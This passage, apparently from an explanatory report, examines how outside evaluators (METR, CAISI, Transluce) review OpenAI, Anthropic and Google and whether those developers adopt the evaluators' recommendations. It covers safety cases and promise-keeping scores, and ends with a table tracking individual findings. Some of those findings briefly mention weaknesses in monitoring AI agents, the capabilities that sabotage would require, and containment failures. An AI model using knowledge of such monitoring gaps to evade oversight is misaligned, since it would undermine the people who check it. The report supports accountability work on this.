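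OpenAI also began to change what its teams must document. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misalignment. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

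In November, OpenAI described safety cases as part of its process, alongside its two safety reviews. The company accepts that requiring more evidence of alignment during training will slow releases. An evaluator should check whether teams write the safety cases before managers have made their decisions.

OpenAI published its guidelines on the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a decision outsiders know about because the company announced it. If a safety team persuades managers to drop a model before the public has heard of it, there may be no public record. Counting patched flaws, which can all be listed, will therefore miss some of a safety team's most important work.

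The safety cases are also hard to credit to METR, because by November OpenAI was under pressure from California's lawsuit, the White House accord and its own containment failures.

### Advice that developers narrowed or left open

METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment in OpenAI's models, but the November agreement covers only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. METR can set its own priorities within that scope. According to thezvi, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was narrower than METR's proposal. A further assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope.

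None of the four evaluators OpenAI chose will mainly check whether the company follows its own safety rules. After their first assessment, OpenAI and Transluce plan about eight weeks of further work in early 2027, when Transluce would also get information on how test results affect release decisions. If that happens, safety staff may have to explain how they turned a test result into advice.

Google has also faced criticism from people without access to its models. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short safety document about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused it of breaking commitments that developers had made at a summit in Seoul. Google said it was keeping them. When it launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it published the safety document the same day. The criticism may have contributed to the earlier publication, but Google could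 have had other reasons, and publishing sooner doesn't show that the tests had improved.

### Scores for keeping promises

In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues tried to compare developers more systematically by scoring 16 companies on eight promises made to the White House in 2023. They used a detailed rubric and the companies' public disclosures. OpenAI came first with 83%, while the average was just over 50%. The average for protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of those companies may have had good security but disclosed little about it.

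In 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues judged 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. They measure how good a company's written plan is, so a company could score badly and still do everything it promised.

Both sets of scores predate the White House accord and the current enforcement powers in Europe and California, and companies have since rewritten their policies. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, whose criticisms thezvi lists, says that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't provide enough assurance about risk. A study that scores companies only on their current promises could reward one for dropping a promise it might have broken. New studies should therefore keep a copy of each promise and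 record when the company changes it.

### A record of recommendations

A reader can judge a developer better by tracking individual recommendations than by comparing overall scores. The record below uses cases from 2025 and 2026. A question mark indicates something to ask the developer.

| Finding or recommendation | Accepted? | Done? | Checked by an outsider? | Reason for refusal or delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
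| METR to Anthropic: state which capabilities sabotage would require | Yes | Yes, within a week | Yes, METR read the revision | None needed |
| METR to Anthropic: monitor nearly all use of Claude Code | ? | Partly | ? | ? |
| METR to Anthropic: fix weaknesses in monitoring | Yes | Some | METR reported that some were patched | ? |
| METR to Anthropic: reveal part of one redacted passage | ? | Not in the draft METR reviewed | METR saw the full passage | Intellectual property or public safety |
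| METR to OpenAI: survey misalignment broadly | In part | Agreement covers one training run | METR will do the work | First phase only |
| CAISI to OpenAI: fix two flaws in ChatGPT Agent | Yes | Yes, within one business day | ? | None needed |

The most serious recommendation still open, and how long it has been open, is a better measure of a developer than the percentage of recommendations it has adopted. In a percentage, clarifying a paragraph would count as much as monitoring thousands of agents. Refusing a recommendation can be reasonable if the developer explains why and an evaluator with access to the confidential details agrees.

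Charnock and colleagues want each developer to publish which recommendations it will adopt, with a plan and regular progress reports. It would be easier to judge the safety team itself if those reports also recorded whether the people who made the original decision answered the evaluator or left it to a manager or lawyer, and whether the team had already raised the problem internally. If the team had raised it, and managers acted only after an outsider repeated the warning, the review changed the managers' behaviour more than the team's.
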